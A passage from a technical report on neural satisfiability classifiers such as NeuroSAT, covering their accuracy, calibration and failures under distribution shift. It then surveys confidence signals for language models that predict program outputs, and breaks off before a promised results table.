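*Predicting Propositional Satisfiability via End-to-End Learning* (Cameron, Chen and colleagues, 2020) replaced the handmade features with a neural network that takes the whole formula as input. The formula becomes a table with a row for each clause and a column for each variable, and each filled cell records whether the variable is negated. Each layer updates every filled cell from its own value and the averages over its row, its column and the whole table. After eight layers, the network averages all the cells and turns the result into a probability. Reordering the clauses or variables does not change the output, so Cameron and colleagues call the network exchangeable. An ordinary image-recognition network, which lacks this property, did no better than guessing.

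They also trained NeuroSAT's architecture and a random forest on the same data, with 10,000 formulas per size. The table shows accuracy on 600-variable formulas.

| Classifier | Trained on 600 variables | Trained on 100 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Exchangeable network | 84% | 81% |
| NeuroSAT's architecture | 82% | 68% |
| Random forest on handmade features | 81% | 74% |

The exchangeable network in the table also learned to predict satisfying assignments, which gave it more information in training. Its lead over the forest at 600 variables is small for a test set of 1,000 formulas. The gap was wider when averaged over all sizes, with 79% for the network and 73% for the forest. The network's clearest advantage is in the last column, where training on formulas that take milliseconds to solve made it nearly as accurate as training on formulas that take hours.

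In another test, Cameron and colleagues removed random clauses one at a time from a formula that the network had classified as unsatisfiable. Removing a clause can never make a formula harder to satisfy, and the predicted probability of satisfiability rose as it should. They also found that the network's internal representations varied less between large formulas than between small ones. The distribution of scores may therefore change with size. Such a change could leave the scores badly calibrated without showing up in accuracy, which depends only on which side of 50% each score falls.

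### Messages and votes in NeuroSAT

NeuroSAT represents a formula as a network of points, one for each literal and one for each clause, with links between each clause and its literals and between each literal and its negation. Every point has an embedding, a list of 128 numbers. All literals start with the same embedding, and so do all clauses. Each round has two steps:

1. Every clause adds up messages from its literals and updates its embedding. A message is a learned function of the sender's embedding.
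2. Every literal adds up messages from its clauses, combines them with the embedding of its negation, and updates its own.

After 26 rounds, a small network converts each literal's embedding into a single number, its vote. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−y)) turns the average vote y into a probability of satisfiability. An average of −0.5 gives 38%, and an average of 8 gives 99.97%. Training minimizes the log loss of this probability.

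Selsam and colleagues designed the training formulas so that crude statistics would not reveal whether a formula was satisfiable. They added random clauses to a formula until it became unsatisfiable, then negated one literal in the last clause to get a satisfiable partner. For example, (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₂) is true only when both variables are true. Adding (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂) makes it unsatisfiable, while adding (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂) does not. The partner is always satisfiable because any assignment that satisfied the earlier clauses must make every literal in the last one false, so negating one of them makes that clause true. With 40 variables, the two formulas in a pair have almost 200 clauses each and differ in one literal out of about a thousand.

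### Why "unsatisfiable" is the default

Selsam and colleagues plotted the votes round by round for a satisfiable formula with 20 variables. For several rounds almost every vote was slightly negative, a weak prediction of "unsatisfiable". A few scattered votes then turned positive, but not enough to move the average. Suddenly all the votes became strongly positive and then stopped changing. At the same point, the literals' embeddings usually separate into two clusters, one for the literals that are true in a satisfying assignment and one for those that are false. Trying both ways of labelling the clusters true and false recovers the assignment.

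When the network predicts "unsatisfiable", this jump never happens, and the votes stay weakly negative for as long as the network runs. NeuroSAT also made more errors on satisfiable formulas than on unsatisfiable ones. On new 40-variable formulas, it was right on 96% of the unsatisfiable ones and 73% of the satisfiable ones, or 85% overall. The forest of Xu and colleagues made both kinds of error about equally often.

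At these rates, among 100 satisfiable and 100 unsatisfiable formulas, NeuroSAT would predict "satisfiable" 77 times and be right 73 times (95%). It would predict "unsatisfiable" 123 times, and 27 of those formulas (22%) would be satisfiable. Calibrated scores would average about 95% in the first group and 22% in the second. Scores of 99.9% throughout the first group would be overconfident, while weak negative votes in the second could be about right. Selsam and colleagues describe the votes in words and coloured plots, which are not precise enough to check calibration in either group. They report no calibration error for their classifier, and neither do Xu and colleagues or Cameron and colleagues.

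Calibration matters less for high scores, because checking a recovered assignment against the clauses quickly proves that the formula is satisfiable. NeuroSAT's embeddings yielded a correct assignment for 70% of satisfiable formulas. In a set of 100 satisfiable and 100 unsatisfiable formulas, that leaves 130 unresolved, 30 of them satisfiable. For these 130, the score has to serve as a probability.

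The meaning of a low score depends on the size of the formula and the number of rounds. NeuroSAT solved fewer than 10% of satisfiable 200-variable formulas in 26 rounds and 25% in about four times as many rounds. If it solves 10 of 100 satisfiable formulas and there are also 100 unsatisfiable ones, 90 of the 190 unsolved formulas (47%) are satisfiable. The weak negative vote that suited 40-variable formulas would then underestimate the chance that a formula is satisfiable.

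Averaging the votes can also give a misleading score when a formula is made of separate parts. Suppose a formula has two equally large parts with no variables in common. No messages pass between them, so each literal votes as if its part were the whole formula. If the votes average 8 in a part the network has solved and −0.5 in a part it has not, the overall average is 3.75 and the score is 98%. The whole formula is satisfiable only if both parts are, so multiplying their probabilities would give 38%.

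The asymmetry comes from the training data, not the architecture. Selsam and colleagues trained the same network on a dataset in which every unsatisfiable formula contained one of three small contradictions. This version, NeuroUNSAT, classified every test formula correctly and gave strongly negative votes when it detected a contradiction. They think it memorized the three patterns. If so, its confidence in "unsatisfiable" would be uninformative for a formula with a different contradiction.

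Training data may also explain how the same architecture reached 82% on 600-variable random 3-SAT with only 32 rounds. NeuroSAT rarely finds assignments for 200-variable formulas in so few rounds, so the score probably reflected statistical regularities like those the forest uses. Unlike random 3-SAT, the paired formulas exclude most such regularities.

### A resemblance to approximate optimization

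MaxSAT is the problem of finding an assignment that satisfies as many clauses as possible. One approximate method replaces each variable with a unit vector and adds a vector for "true". It moves the vectors to increase a measure of how many clauses they satisfy, then makes a variable true if its vector points in roughly the same direction as the "true" vector. Hůla, Mojžíšek and Janota (2024), in *Understanding GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability through Approximation Algorithms*, argue that NeuroSAT does something similar. They calculated the measure from a simplified NeuroSAT's embeddings after every round, on several hundred formulas with two literals per clause, and found that it rose over the rounds.

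Classifying formulas without the votes, by how cleanly the literals' embeddings separated into two clusters, gave 85% accuracy, the same as with the votes. This result supports the view that the score mainly measures whether the search has settled on an assignment.

Mojžíšek, Hůla and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving*, directly tracked the number of unsatisfied clauses in networks trained to output assignments. The number fell quickly at first and then slowly, as in other iterative optimization methods. On 40-variable formulas from NeuroSAT's generator, one network satisfied every clause in 79% of the satisfiable formulas and all but one clause in 96% of the unsatisfiable ones. One unsatisfied clause is the best possible result for an unsatisfiable formula from this generator, because the formula was satisfiable until its last clause was added. A search that stops with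 one clause unsatisfied may therefore have found the optimum of an unsatisfiable formula or narrowly missed a solution to a satisfiable one. An approximate optimizer cannot distinguish these cases, which would explain why NeuroSAT's low scores never indicate high confidence that a formula is unsatisfiable.

Running the search again from different random embeddings solves more formulas, but the gains level off. Hůla and colleagues solved 3,990 of 5,000 satisfiable formulas with one start, 4,442 with 16 and 4,457 with 32. If each start had an independent 20% chance of failing on any formula, 16 starts would leave essentially none unsolved. But the failures concentrate on certain formulas, so many failed runs are only slightly better evidence of unsatisfiability than a few. If the set also included 5,000 unsatisfiable formulas, 17% of the unsolved formulas would be satisfiable after one start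 and 10% after 32.

*Concept Learning in the Wild* (Shoham, Cohen et al., 2024) describes the search in more detail, based almost entirely on satisfiable formulas. After one round, NeuroSAT's embeddings encode a majority rule, which makes a variable true if it appears at least as often plain as negated. Later embeddings encode the current assignment and each variable's support, which is the number of clauses that it alone makes true. Flipping a variable with high support would make many clauses false, so support acts as a measure of confidence in each variable's value. In one set of formulas, the embeddings correctly identified 81% of the variables with zero support in successful runs, but only 46% in runs that ended far from any solution. The embeddings may therefore contain information about failure that the average vote does not use, although the paper does not test them as a confidence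 score.

### Formulas that must get the same score

NeuroSAT gives some pairs of formulas the same score even though only one formula in each pair is satisfiable. *On the Expressive Power of GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability* (Peltonen and Wattenhofer, 2026) gives an example with three variables. The first formula requires x₁ = x₃, x₁ ≠ x₂ and x₂ ≠ x₃, and setting x₁ and x₃ to true and x₂ to false satisfies it. The second formula changes the last condition to x₂ = x₃, which makes all three variables equal and contradicts x₁ ≠ x₂. Each condition takes two clauses of two literals, such as (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂) for x₁ ≠ x₂. In both formulas, every literal appears in exactly two clauses. All literals start with the same embedding and receive the same messages, so their embeddings stay identical in every round and the two formulas get the same score.

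The Weisfeiler-Leman test is a general way to find such pairs. It gives all points of the same kind one colour, then repeatedly recolours each point based on its colour and its neighbours' colours. If two formulas end up with the same number of points of each colour, no message-passing network like NeuroSAT can distinguish them. Stronger versions of the test colour groups of k points at once, and some more elaborate networks match their power. Peltonen and Wattenhofer prove that no fixed k is enough. For every n, there is a satisfiable and an unsatisfiable 3-SAT formula, each with O(n) variables, that the test with k = n cannot separate.

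More training cannot separate such pairs, just as it cannot separate formulas with identical summary features. The best possible score is the share of these formulas that is satisfiable. If the two three-variable formulas are equally common, that score is 50%, and it stops being calibrated if their proportions change. The basic test also cannot distinguish any two formulas with the same number of variables when every clause has three literals and every literal appears in three clauses. Deciding satisfiability for these formulas is still NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as SAT in general.

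The limit applies to networks that start all literals with the same embedding. Cardillo, Khyari and Straccia (2025), in *MILP-SAT-GNN*, prove that adding a random number to each point removes the limit for any finite set of formulas. Some network can then classify each formula in the set correctly with probability as close to 1 as desired. The proof does not show that training would find such a network or that it would work on other formulas. The random numbers also make the score random, so the same formula can get a different score in each run.

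The limit matters more often for some families of formulas than for others. In random 3-SAT, the basic test usually distinguishes the literals within three or four rounds, so indistinguishable formulas are unlikely to explain why accuracy stays near 80%. Formulas from SAT competitions are often more regular. Peltonen and Wattenhofer examined 448 satisfiable ones and found that in 214 of them, every satisfying assignment gives different values to some literals that the test cannot distinguish. A network limited to the basic test cannot output a satisfying assignment for these 214 formulas. It might still predict correctly that they are satisfiable, but it would have to do so without finding an assignment, whereas NeuroSAT's high scores usually come from finding one.

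## Satisfiability classifiers on formula families they were not trained on

A satisfiability classifier trained on one family of formulas often does little better than guessing on another. It also loses accuracy on larger formulas from its own family. Studies of these shifts have mostly measured accuracy, not whether the classifier's confidence falls with it. A program can check a satisfying assignment or a proof of unsatisfiability for a formula from any family, so trusting one doesn't require a calibrated score.

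### From one family to another

*G4SATBench* (Li, Guo and Si, 2023) compared message-passing networks on seven generators of formulas. Two produce random formulas. These are 3-SAT at the phase transition and SR, the generator of near-identical pairs that Selsam and colleagues built for NeuroSAT. Two imitate industrial formulas. Community attachment groups variables that mostly share clauses with each other, and popularity-similarity makes some variables occur far more often than others. The last three encode whether a graph has k points that are all linked to each other (clique), k points that together touch every link (vertex cover), or k points such that every other point is linked to at least one of them (dominating set).

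Every network was at least 93% accurate on small formulas (25 to 45 variables on average) from the family it was trained on. NeuroSAT and a second network usually did poorly on families they had not been trained on. Training on SR gave the best transfer to other families.

Fu, Tompkins and colleagues (2025) measured transfer from SR in more detail in *Structure based SAT dataset for analysing GNN generalisation*. They trained a graph isomorphism network, another message-passing design, on eight overlapping subsets of SR formulas with 10 to 40 variables. The table gives the range of accuracy over the eight subsets. For comparison, the middle column shows the accuracy Li and colleagues obtained by training the same design on the test family. Half the formulas in each family are satisfiable, so guessing gives 50%.

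| Test family | Trained on the test family | Trained on SR |
|---|---|---|
| Random 3-SAT | 95.4% | 88.3–93.5% |
| Popularity-similarity | 97.0% | 86.9–95.4% |
| Community attachment | 98.1% | 63.6–75.7% |
| Vertex cover | 99.97% | 55.9–65.5% |
| Dominating set | 99.7% | 54.8–64.6% |
| Clique | 97.6% | 48.8–57.2% |
| Graph colouring | – | 47.6–59.6% |
| Graph automorphism | – | 46.8–53.6% |

The network can learn the three graph problems in the middle column almost perfectly, so its design does not limit it there. On industrial formulas, results ranged from 57% to 86%, but the test had only 12 formulas, so each one counts for about 8 percentage points. NeuroSAT averaged 65–69% on a mixture of other families after training on SR, but only 53–56% after training on popularity-similarity formulas and about 50% after training on graph colouring.

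Neither study measured calibration. If the network's average confidence on clique formulas stayed at 95%, it would be overconfident by about 40 points. The scores can still be useful when accuracy is near 50%. Suppose every satisfiable formula in a new family scores 30% and every unsatisfiable one scores 10%. The classifier labels them all unsatisfiable and is right half the time, but lowering its threshold from 50% to 20% would make it right every time. Accuracy would also be 50% if the scores were unrelated to the answers, in which case no adjustment would help.

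### Size, clause ratio and structure

NeuroSAT also loses accuracy on larger formulas from its own generator. Fu and colleagues trained it on SR formulas with 10 to 40 variables and measured accuracies of 93–96% at that size, 65–74% at 40 to 100 variables, and 54–59% at 100 to 200. Accuracy usually fell less on random 3-SAT, whose statistical regularities hold at many sizes, and was still above 70% at 100 to 200 variables for most training subsets.

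Distribution shift can also raise accuracy. NeuroSAT trained on random 3-SAT with about 4.7 clauses per variable was 95.5% accurate at that ratio, 97.6% at a ratio of 3.5 and 99.4% at 6. If its confidence stayed the same at the other two ratios, it would become slightly underconfident.

Structural measures might help identify risky families, much as cluster profiles did for black-box optimization. Modularity, for example, is high when a formula's graph divides into groups with few links between them. Popularity-similarity formulas have slightly lower modularity than SR formulas, and the network did better on them after training on the low-modularity half of SR (91.6%) than on the high-modularity half (86.9%).

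But a single measure can fail to show a large difference between formula families. Average modularity is 0.38 for SR, 0.45 for random 3-SAT and 0.47 for clique formulas. The last two are almost equally far from SR in modularity, yet the network trained on SR is about 90% accurate on one and close to chance on the other.

Formulas can also differ in important ways that are hard to measure. One is the size of the backbone, the set of literals that are true in every satisfying assignment. Fu and colleagues tested NeuroSAT on satisfiable random 3-SAT formulas that all had 100 variables and 403 clauses. Accuracy was 97% with a backbone of 10 literals, 72% with 50 and 43% with 90. Every error was a false "unsatisfiable", which is consistent with a failed search for a satisfying assignment. Users cannot easily screen for large backbones, because finding the backbone generally takes more work than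 solving the formula.

Adding or removing clauses can make a classifier fail even when the formula stays logically equivalent. Modern solvers derive new clauses that follow from the original ones, so adding these learned clauses never changes whether a formula is satisfiable. Fu and colleagues trained NeuroSAT on SR formulas with about 16 learned clauses for every 100 original ones. It was then 99.9% accurate on random 3-SAT formulas with learned clauses and 50.0% accurate on those without. The learned clauses for an unsatisfiable formula come from a proof of unsatisfiability, so the network may have learned to recognize pieces of proofs. Without learned clauses, it probably gave nearly every formula the same answer.

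### Finding an assignment

Li and colleagues separately trained networks to output satisfying assignments and tested them on satisfiable formulas. NeuroSAT solved 0.3% of small community attachment formulas when trained to reproduce one stored solution, and 89% when trained with a penalty for unsatisfied clauses. These formulas can have many solutions, so a single stored solution is a poor training target.

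The ability to find assignments transferred more widely than the ability to predict satisfiability. On small formulas, NeuroSAT did well on other families after training on any of the random or industrial-style generators. Training on one of the three graph problems transferred poorly. On medium formulas, which averaged 70 to 120 variables, transfer was limited.

The difference in results between the two tasks suggests that classifiers do more than search for assignments. The best assignment network solved 71% of the satisfiable medium community attachment formulas. A classifier that answered "satisfiable" only when it found an assignment, and found them at that rate, would be right on 71% of the satisfiable formulas and all the unsatisfiable ones, or 85% overall. NeuroSAT's classifier reached 99.6%. It may search better than the assignment network, but it may also use statistical traits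 of the generator's formulas that other families lack.

### Formulas altered to cause errors

Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, searched for formulas close to NeuroSAT's training data that it gets wrong. They used only edits that leave the answer known:

- In a satisfiable formula with a known solution, they added or removed literals but kept at least one literal in every clause that the solution makes true.
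- In an unsatisfiable formula, they either removed literals, which makes clauses harder to satisfy, or added clauses.

For example, setting x₁ to true and x₂ to false satisfies (x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃). Removing x₂ from the first clause and ¬x₁ from the second gives (x₁ ∨ x₃) ∧ (¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃), which the same assignment also satisfies.

To choose the edits, they represented the presence of each literal in each clause by a number between 0 and 1. They adjusted these numbers in the direction that most increased the network's loss, then converted them back into a formula. The edits could change up to 5% of the literals or add 25% more clauses.

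On formulas with 10 to 40 variables, random edits lowered accuracy from 89.1% to 86.4%, while the chosen edits lowered it to 50.0%. On formulas with 50 to 100 variables, the chosen edits lowered it from 81.1% to 39.4%. Accuracy fell most on satisfiable formulas, to below 20%. Changing two literals in a thousand was enough to bring it below 50%. NeuroSAT typically reached its answer on unedited satisfiable formulas after about 15 rounds of message passing. On edited ones it almost never reached the right answer, and when it did, it took longer.

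The slower convergence suggests that the edits made the search harder. Removing literals from a satisfiable formula can leave it with only a few solutions and therefore a larger backbone. This is especially likely for a satisfiable SR formula, because changing just one literal can make it unsatisfiable.

Removing literals caused NeuroSAT to classify about 30% of unsatisfiable formulas as satisfiable, although this edit only constrains a formula further. Slow search cannot explain these errors, because an unsatisfiable formula has no satisfying assignment to find. The network must be responding to something that usually accompanies satisfiability, such as a surface pattern or an assignment that satisfies almost every clause.

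Geisler and colleagues suggest that the training data may cover only an easier part of the problem or contain misleading surface features, or that the network may be too limited to represent a better method. Their results do not show which cause matters most. Running the network on the edited satisfiable formulas for many more rounds would help distinguish these causes, since late recoveries would suggest slow search.

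Ten more epochs of training that included edited formulas raised accuracy under attack only from 50.0% to 54.0%. Accuracy on outside collections also changed little, rising from 86.0% to 86.9% on UNI3SAT and falling from 66.1% to 63.7% on the benchmark library SATLIB, where the drop was within the variation between runs.

### Training data that imitate the target family

A user who knows which family to expect can generate training formulas that resemble it. *Target-Aware Data Augmentation for SAT Prediction* (Gal, Ascher and Haber, 2026) does this without running a solver. To make a satisfiable formula, its generator picks a random assignment and writes clauses that the assignment satisfies. It matches the target family's clause lengths, how unevenly variables occur, and the slack of each clause, meaning the number of true literals beyond the one required. To make an unsatisfiable formula,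 it picks a few variables and includes a clause for every combination of their signs, such as all eight three-literal clauses on three variables. It then adds clauses in the style of the target.

For 200 variables, the generator produces a satisfiable and an unsatisfiable formula in 7 milliseconds, compared with 525 milliseconds for the usual method of generating formulas and solving them. But a network trained on 10,000 of the generator's formulas was only 64.0% accurate on small random 3-SAT. Matching the synthetic formulas to the target did help, since accuracy was close to 50% with unmatched ones. Networks in the study by Li and colleagues reached about 95% on the same kind of formula after training on 160,000 formulas from the real generator.

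The unsatisfiable formulas may be a weak point because each contains all eight possible clauses on some three variables, which a random 3-SAT formula with dozens of variables almost never does. A network could learn to detect these clauses, as NeuroUNSAT apparently did with its three contradictions. Gal and colleagues warn that their method does not guarantee good results on entirely new families and that networks may overfit to such artifacts.

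The transfer tests cover only SR and other sizes of 3-SAT, and they measure the share of clauses that the network's assignments satisfy. The network satisfied 94% of clauses in small satisfiable formulas, but a solution must satisfy every clause, and a random assignment satisfies 87.5% of three-literal clauses on average. Measuring slack also requires an assignment, so matching slack for a new family requires some solved formulas.

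### Language models across the phase transition

Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025), in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, gave language models random 3-SAT formulas with at most 10 variables and between 1 and 11 clauses per variable. They presented each formula either as a list of clauses or as a puzzle about choosing dishes to suit every guest. The model had to give a satisfying assignment or report that none exists. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 did well on formulas with few or many clauses per variable, but their accuracy fell to about 10% near the phase transition. DeepSeek R1, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering, was more accurate near the transition than the other four were on the easy formulas.

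Formulas with many clauses are usually unsatisfiable, and Hazra and colleagues suggest that the four weaker models may have associated long inputs with unsatisfiability. That shortcut would fail near the transition and in any family whose long formulas are mostly satisfiable. R1's reasoning resembled a backtracking search, but it sometimes declared a formula unsatisfiable before exploring every branch. In those cases, its verdict had the same weakness as a low NeuroSAT score. Its search was also less orderly on the menu puzzles than on the equivalent lists of clauses.

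These models are from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones are far more capable, so the figures do not describe current accuracy. The study also did not measure confidence. Ten variables allow only 1,024 assignments, which an ordinary program can check almost instantly. Hazra and colleagues recommend combining language models with a solver.

### Possible warning signals

If slow search causes many of the errors on new families, running more rounds of message passing should correct some of them, and a prediction that changes with extra rounds would deserve less confidence. Fu and colleagues tried 200 rounds instead of 32 on graph colouring formulas, but accuracy rose by only about 1 percentage point, so slow search explains little of the loss on that family. Li and colleagues found that, within the training family, networks trained with 32 rounds also worked well with 16 or 64.

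Votes that settle slowly may also warn of an error, because NeuroSAT converges slowly on edited formulas. But weak votes are normal on unsatisfiable formulas too, so they do not distinguish those formulas from failed searches. Settling does not guarantee success either. Li and colleagues tracked the assignments in networks trained on SR and random 3-SAT, and found that a network could settle on an assignment that left some clauses unsatisfied and then have difficulty moving away from it. These observations come from formulas in or near the training family, so they do not show whether unsettled votes predict errors on a new family.

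Disagreement between networks can warn of errors only if the networks make different mistakes. Five networks that classify every clique formula as unsatisfiable agree perfectly and are wrong on half of a balanced set. Fu and colleagues trained three network designs several times each but compared overall accuracy, so their experiments do not test disagreement as a warning signal. Overall accuracy reveals little about agreement on individual formulas, since two networks that are each 67% accurate could agree on every formula or on as few as 34% of them.

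### Answers that come with a certificate

A classifier's answer needs a confidence score because the user cannot check it. *Learning Better Representations From Less Data For Propositional Satisfiability* (Ghanem, Schmitt and colleagues, 2024) introduces NeuRes, a network that answers only when it has a satisfying assignment or a proof of unsatisfiability, which the user can check.

The proofs use a rule called resolution, which combines a clause containing x and a clause containing ¬x into a new clause with all their other literals. For example, (x₁ ∨ x₂) and (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂) give x₁, while (¬x₁ ∨ x₂) and (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂) give ¬x₁. Combining x₁ with ¬x₁ gives the empty clause, which no assignment can satisfy, so the four original clauses cannot all be true together.

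At each step, NeuRes selects two clauses to combine, adds the result to the formula and proposes an assignment. A conventional program checks the assignment and the proof. The run ends when an assignment satisfies the formula, the proof reaches the empty clause, or the run hits a step limit. Ghanem and colleagues trained the network on SR formulas with solutions and proofs from a solver. They replaced a solver's proof whenever the network found a shorter one, which reduced the total size of the training proofs by about 32%.

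Distribution shift cannot make a certified answer wrong. If NeuRes certified 90% of formulas in its training family and 30% in a new one, the shift would cause more timeouts but no wrong answers. A user would know which formulas remained unsolved, but could not tell a classifier's wrong answers from its correct ones.

Formulas that time out still need a probability of satisfiability or a conventional solver, and the right probability depends on the family. Pigeonhole formulas, which state that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with one pigeon per hole, are unsatisfiable, but every resolution proof of this is exponentially long. A search for a resolution proof would time out on the larger ones even if it chose every step perfectly, so a timeout in a family like this would usually mean that the formula is unsatisfiable. In a family with short proofs but rare solutions, most timeouts would be satisfiable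 formulas.

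## Confidence signals in language models that predict program outputs

Checking a satisfying assignment is quick, but the only general way to check a predicted output is to run the program. Anyone who wants to skip that run needs to know how likely the prediction is to be right. Signals of a language model's confidence include the probability of the output text, agreement between repeated answers, and the percentage it gives when prompted for its confidence. Each can be high for a wrong output, particularly when the model misreads the code the same way every time. Few studies have measured these signals on output prediction, and most of the evidence comes from models that write programs or predict their own success.

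### Short functions and execution traces

The standard test of output prediction is CRUXEval, which contains 800 generated Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. The model receives a function and an input and must give the exact output. According to *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the benchmark includes only functions that a programmer at undergraduate level could work out mentally.

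In *CWM* (2025), Meta's FAIR CodeGen team presents the Code World Model, a language model with 32 billion parameters. Its training data include records of Python programs as they ran, among them more than 120 million traced functions. A trace alternates between the line that Python executes and the values of the local variables at that point. For the earlier program that adds the numbers from 1 to 7, except 3 and 6, a shortened trace with one row for each pass through the loop looks like this:

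```
i = 1    total = 1
i = 2    total = 3
i = 3    total = 3
i = 4    total = 7
i = 5    total = 12
i = 6    total = 12
i = 7    total = 19
```

The model learns to write such traces without running the code. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) cites a comparison on a smaller version of the model, in which adding Python traces to the training data raised accuracy at predicting CRUXEval outputs from 44.6% to 73.9%. The final model, which Meta also trained to reason before answering, reached 94.3%.

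Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging Code World Models*, had the model answer CRUXEval by writing out traces. It was right on 85.0% of the functions, wrong on 14.2%, and ran out of space on the rest. Text strings made up 46% of the outputs but 73% of the wrong answers. Rahmani attributes this to tokenization, which divides text into chunks called tokens before the model processes it and can divide the same characters differently in different places. For example, the separator "-." is a single token on its own, but that token does not appear when "a-.-.b" is tokenized, and the model failed to split the string at the separator. An error with a fixed cause like this could recur every time the model answers the question.

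The errors also accumulated when Rahmani chained string functions. Accuracy fell from 75% for two functions to 25% for five. Chains of five functions on numbers, lists and other types gave no errors, but each type had only ten tests.

### Larger programs

*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* covers 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs, mostly solutions to programming contests. Each case pairs a short and a long input to the same program, and models must predict the output for each. In one program, the loop runs 5 times on a five-character input and the output is 9, while on a 1,002-character input it runs 1,002 times and the output is 251502. For the long input, models must also predict the values of certain variables at two points, partway through a loop and just after it. The models could not run code or use other tools.

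| Model and setting | Output, short input | Output, long input | Variables during the loop | Variables after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high reasoning | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| GLM-5.3, high reasoning | 87.2% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, high reasoning | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% |

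In 2,397 matched comparisons on Python programs, answers changed from right to wrong 528 times and from wrong to right 147 times when the input was longer. Longer inputs also make programs take different branches and handle larger numbers, so the number of steps may not be the only cause. The hardest cases were 30 inputs to one routine from NetworkX, a library for analysing graphs. The best setting answered 6 of the 120 questions about them correctly, and the other six settings answered none correctly.

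The study measured only accuracy. If GPT-5.6 Sol had assigned 93% confidence to every answer, it would have been calibrated on the short inputs and overconfident by 16 points on the long ones. More capable models have since appeared, so the best accuracy today is probably higher.

### Outputs, programs and forecasts

A model that predicts a program's output has the complete program and its input, which together determine the answer. A model that judges a program it has written assesses whether the code matches a description, and researchers usually score that judgement with a set of tests. A model that forecasts its own success gives a probability before it produces any answer.

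Results for one of these tasks may not hold for the others. For example, two predicted outputs agree if they are the same apart from formatting, but measuring agreement between programs usually means running them, because programs that look different can behave identically.

### Five signals and how they fail

If a model incorrectly treats `range(1, 8)` in the example program as including 8, it adds 8 to the total and predicts 27 instead of 19.

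A language model computes the probabilities of the output tokens as it writes the answer, so obtaining them takes no extra computation, although some commercial services do not reveal them. Spiess and colleagues tested both the average of the token probabilities and their product. If an output has four tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.60, the product is 0.55 but the average is 0.88, which can hide the one doubtful token. The product shrinks with length, so 100 tokens at 0.99 each give 0.37.

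Confidence signals can be high even when the predicted output is wrong. Once the model's reasoning reaches a total of 27, the model will almost certainly copy "27" into the answer, whether or not the reasoning was sound. Execution traces have the same weakness. When Rahmani tested the Code World Model on long sequences of variable swaps, its main error was to write a line that was not in the program. Every later step then followed from a wrong state, even if the model executed it correctly. When Rahmani supplied the correct lines, the model was still 90% accurate after 128 steps.

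A model can also check its own answer. The user shows it the program, the input and the predicted output, asks whether the output is right, and reads the probability of the word "True". If "True" gets 0.72 and "False" gets 0.08, the normalized confidence is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.08), or 90%. The model has to process the program once more, and the user again needs access to token probabilities. If the model misreads `range(1, 8)` the same way when it checks, it will confirm the wrong output, 27.

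A user can estimate confidence without access to the model's probabilities by asking the same question several times, with some randomness in the model's choices, and measuring how often the answers agree. If seven of ten samples give 19, two give 27 and one gives 9, the confidence in 19 is 70%. A related measure is the entropy of the answers, −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of samples that give each answer. It is 0.80 here and 0 when all the samples agree. Ermilova, Yakupova and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Measure of Trust in Generative AI*, distinguish uncertainty about a question from confidence in one answer. Entropy measures the first, while the 70% is the confidence in the answer 19.

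Ten samples take ten times as much compute as one, which is a lot if each includes a long chain of reasoning. They also give only a coarse estimate, since an answer that the model gives 90% of the time will appear in all ten samples about 35% of the time. The more serious problem is that all ten samples can share a misreading, which gives the answer 27 an agreement of 100%. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this confidence saturation in *NeuroSym-Cal*. They study program writing and combine agreement with the model's rating of its finished program, because repeated errors tend to get lower ratings than correct programs. The ratings of the two groups still overlap.

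Using different models can expose an error that one model always makes. Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, average the models' distributions over answers and calculate the entropy of the result. It splits exactly into two parts:

entropy of the average = average entropy within each model + disagreement between models

If one model always answers 27 and another always answers 19, the entropy within each model is 0. The average of their distributions gives each answer 50%, so its entropy is ln 2, or about 0.69, all of it from disagreement between the models. Using this disagreement as a confidence signal requires samples from at least two models. The signal fails if the models misread the program in the same way, and a weak second model can lower confidence in correct answers by disagreeing with them.

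Verbalized confidence takes only a few extra tokens and is available from any model that can follow the request. But nothing in the procedure ties the number to the computation, so a model can write "95%" after any answer, right or wrong. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tested the small model Gemma 3 4B on trivia questions. It gave near-maximum confidence to 97.7% of its answers, although only 57.2% were right. The stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, compared with 0.701 for the entropy of the first output token. Cacioli also lists an AUROC of 0.999 for ten samples, but that score counts how many samples were correct, so it requires the answer key and does not measure agreement among the samples.

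### Stated confidence on output prediction

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Open the Oyster*, measured verbalized confidence on output prediction by having six models answer the CRUXEval questions and give a percentage chance that each answer was right. The study's "ECE" is the average gap between each confidence and its outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), not the binned measure used elsewhere in this report. A model that always states 70% and is right 70% of the time has a binned ECE of 0 but an average gap of 0.42.

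The study reports standard Brier scores and a second score, 1 − B/(p(1 − p)), where B is the Brier score and p is the average confidence. The average confidence can be calculated from these two scores. For DeepSeek-V3, B is 0.257 and the second score is −1.886, so p(1 − p) is 0.257/2.886 = 0.089 and p is about 90%. The same calculation on the scores after recalibration gives the approximate accuracy, because recalibration brings average confidence close to accuracy. The table shows the results for CRUXEval outputs.

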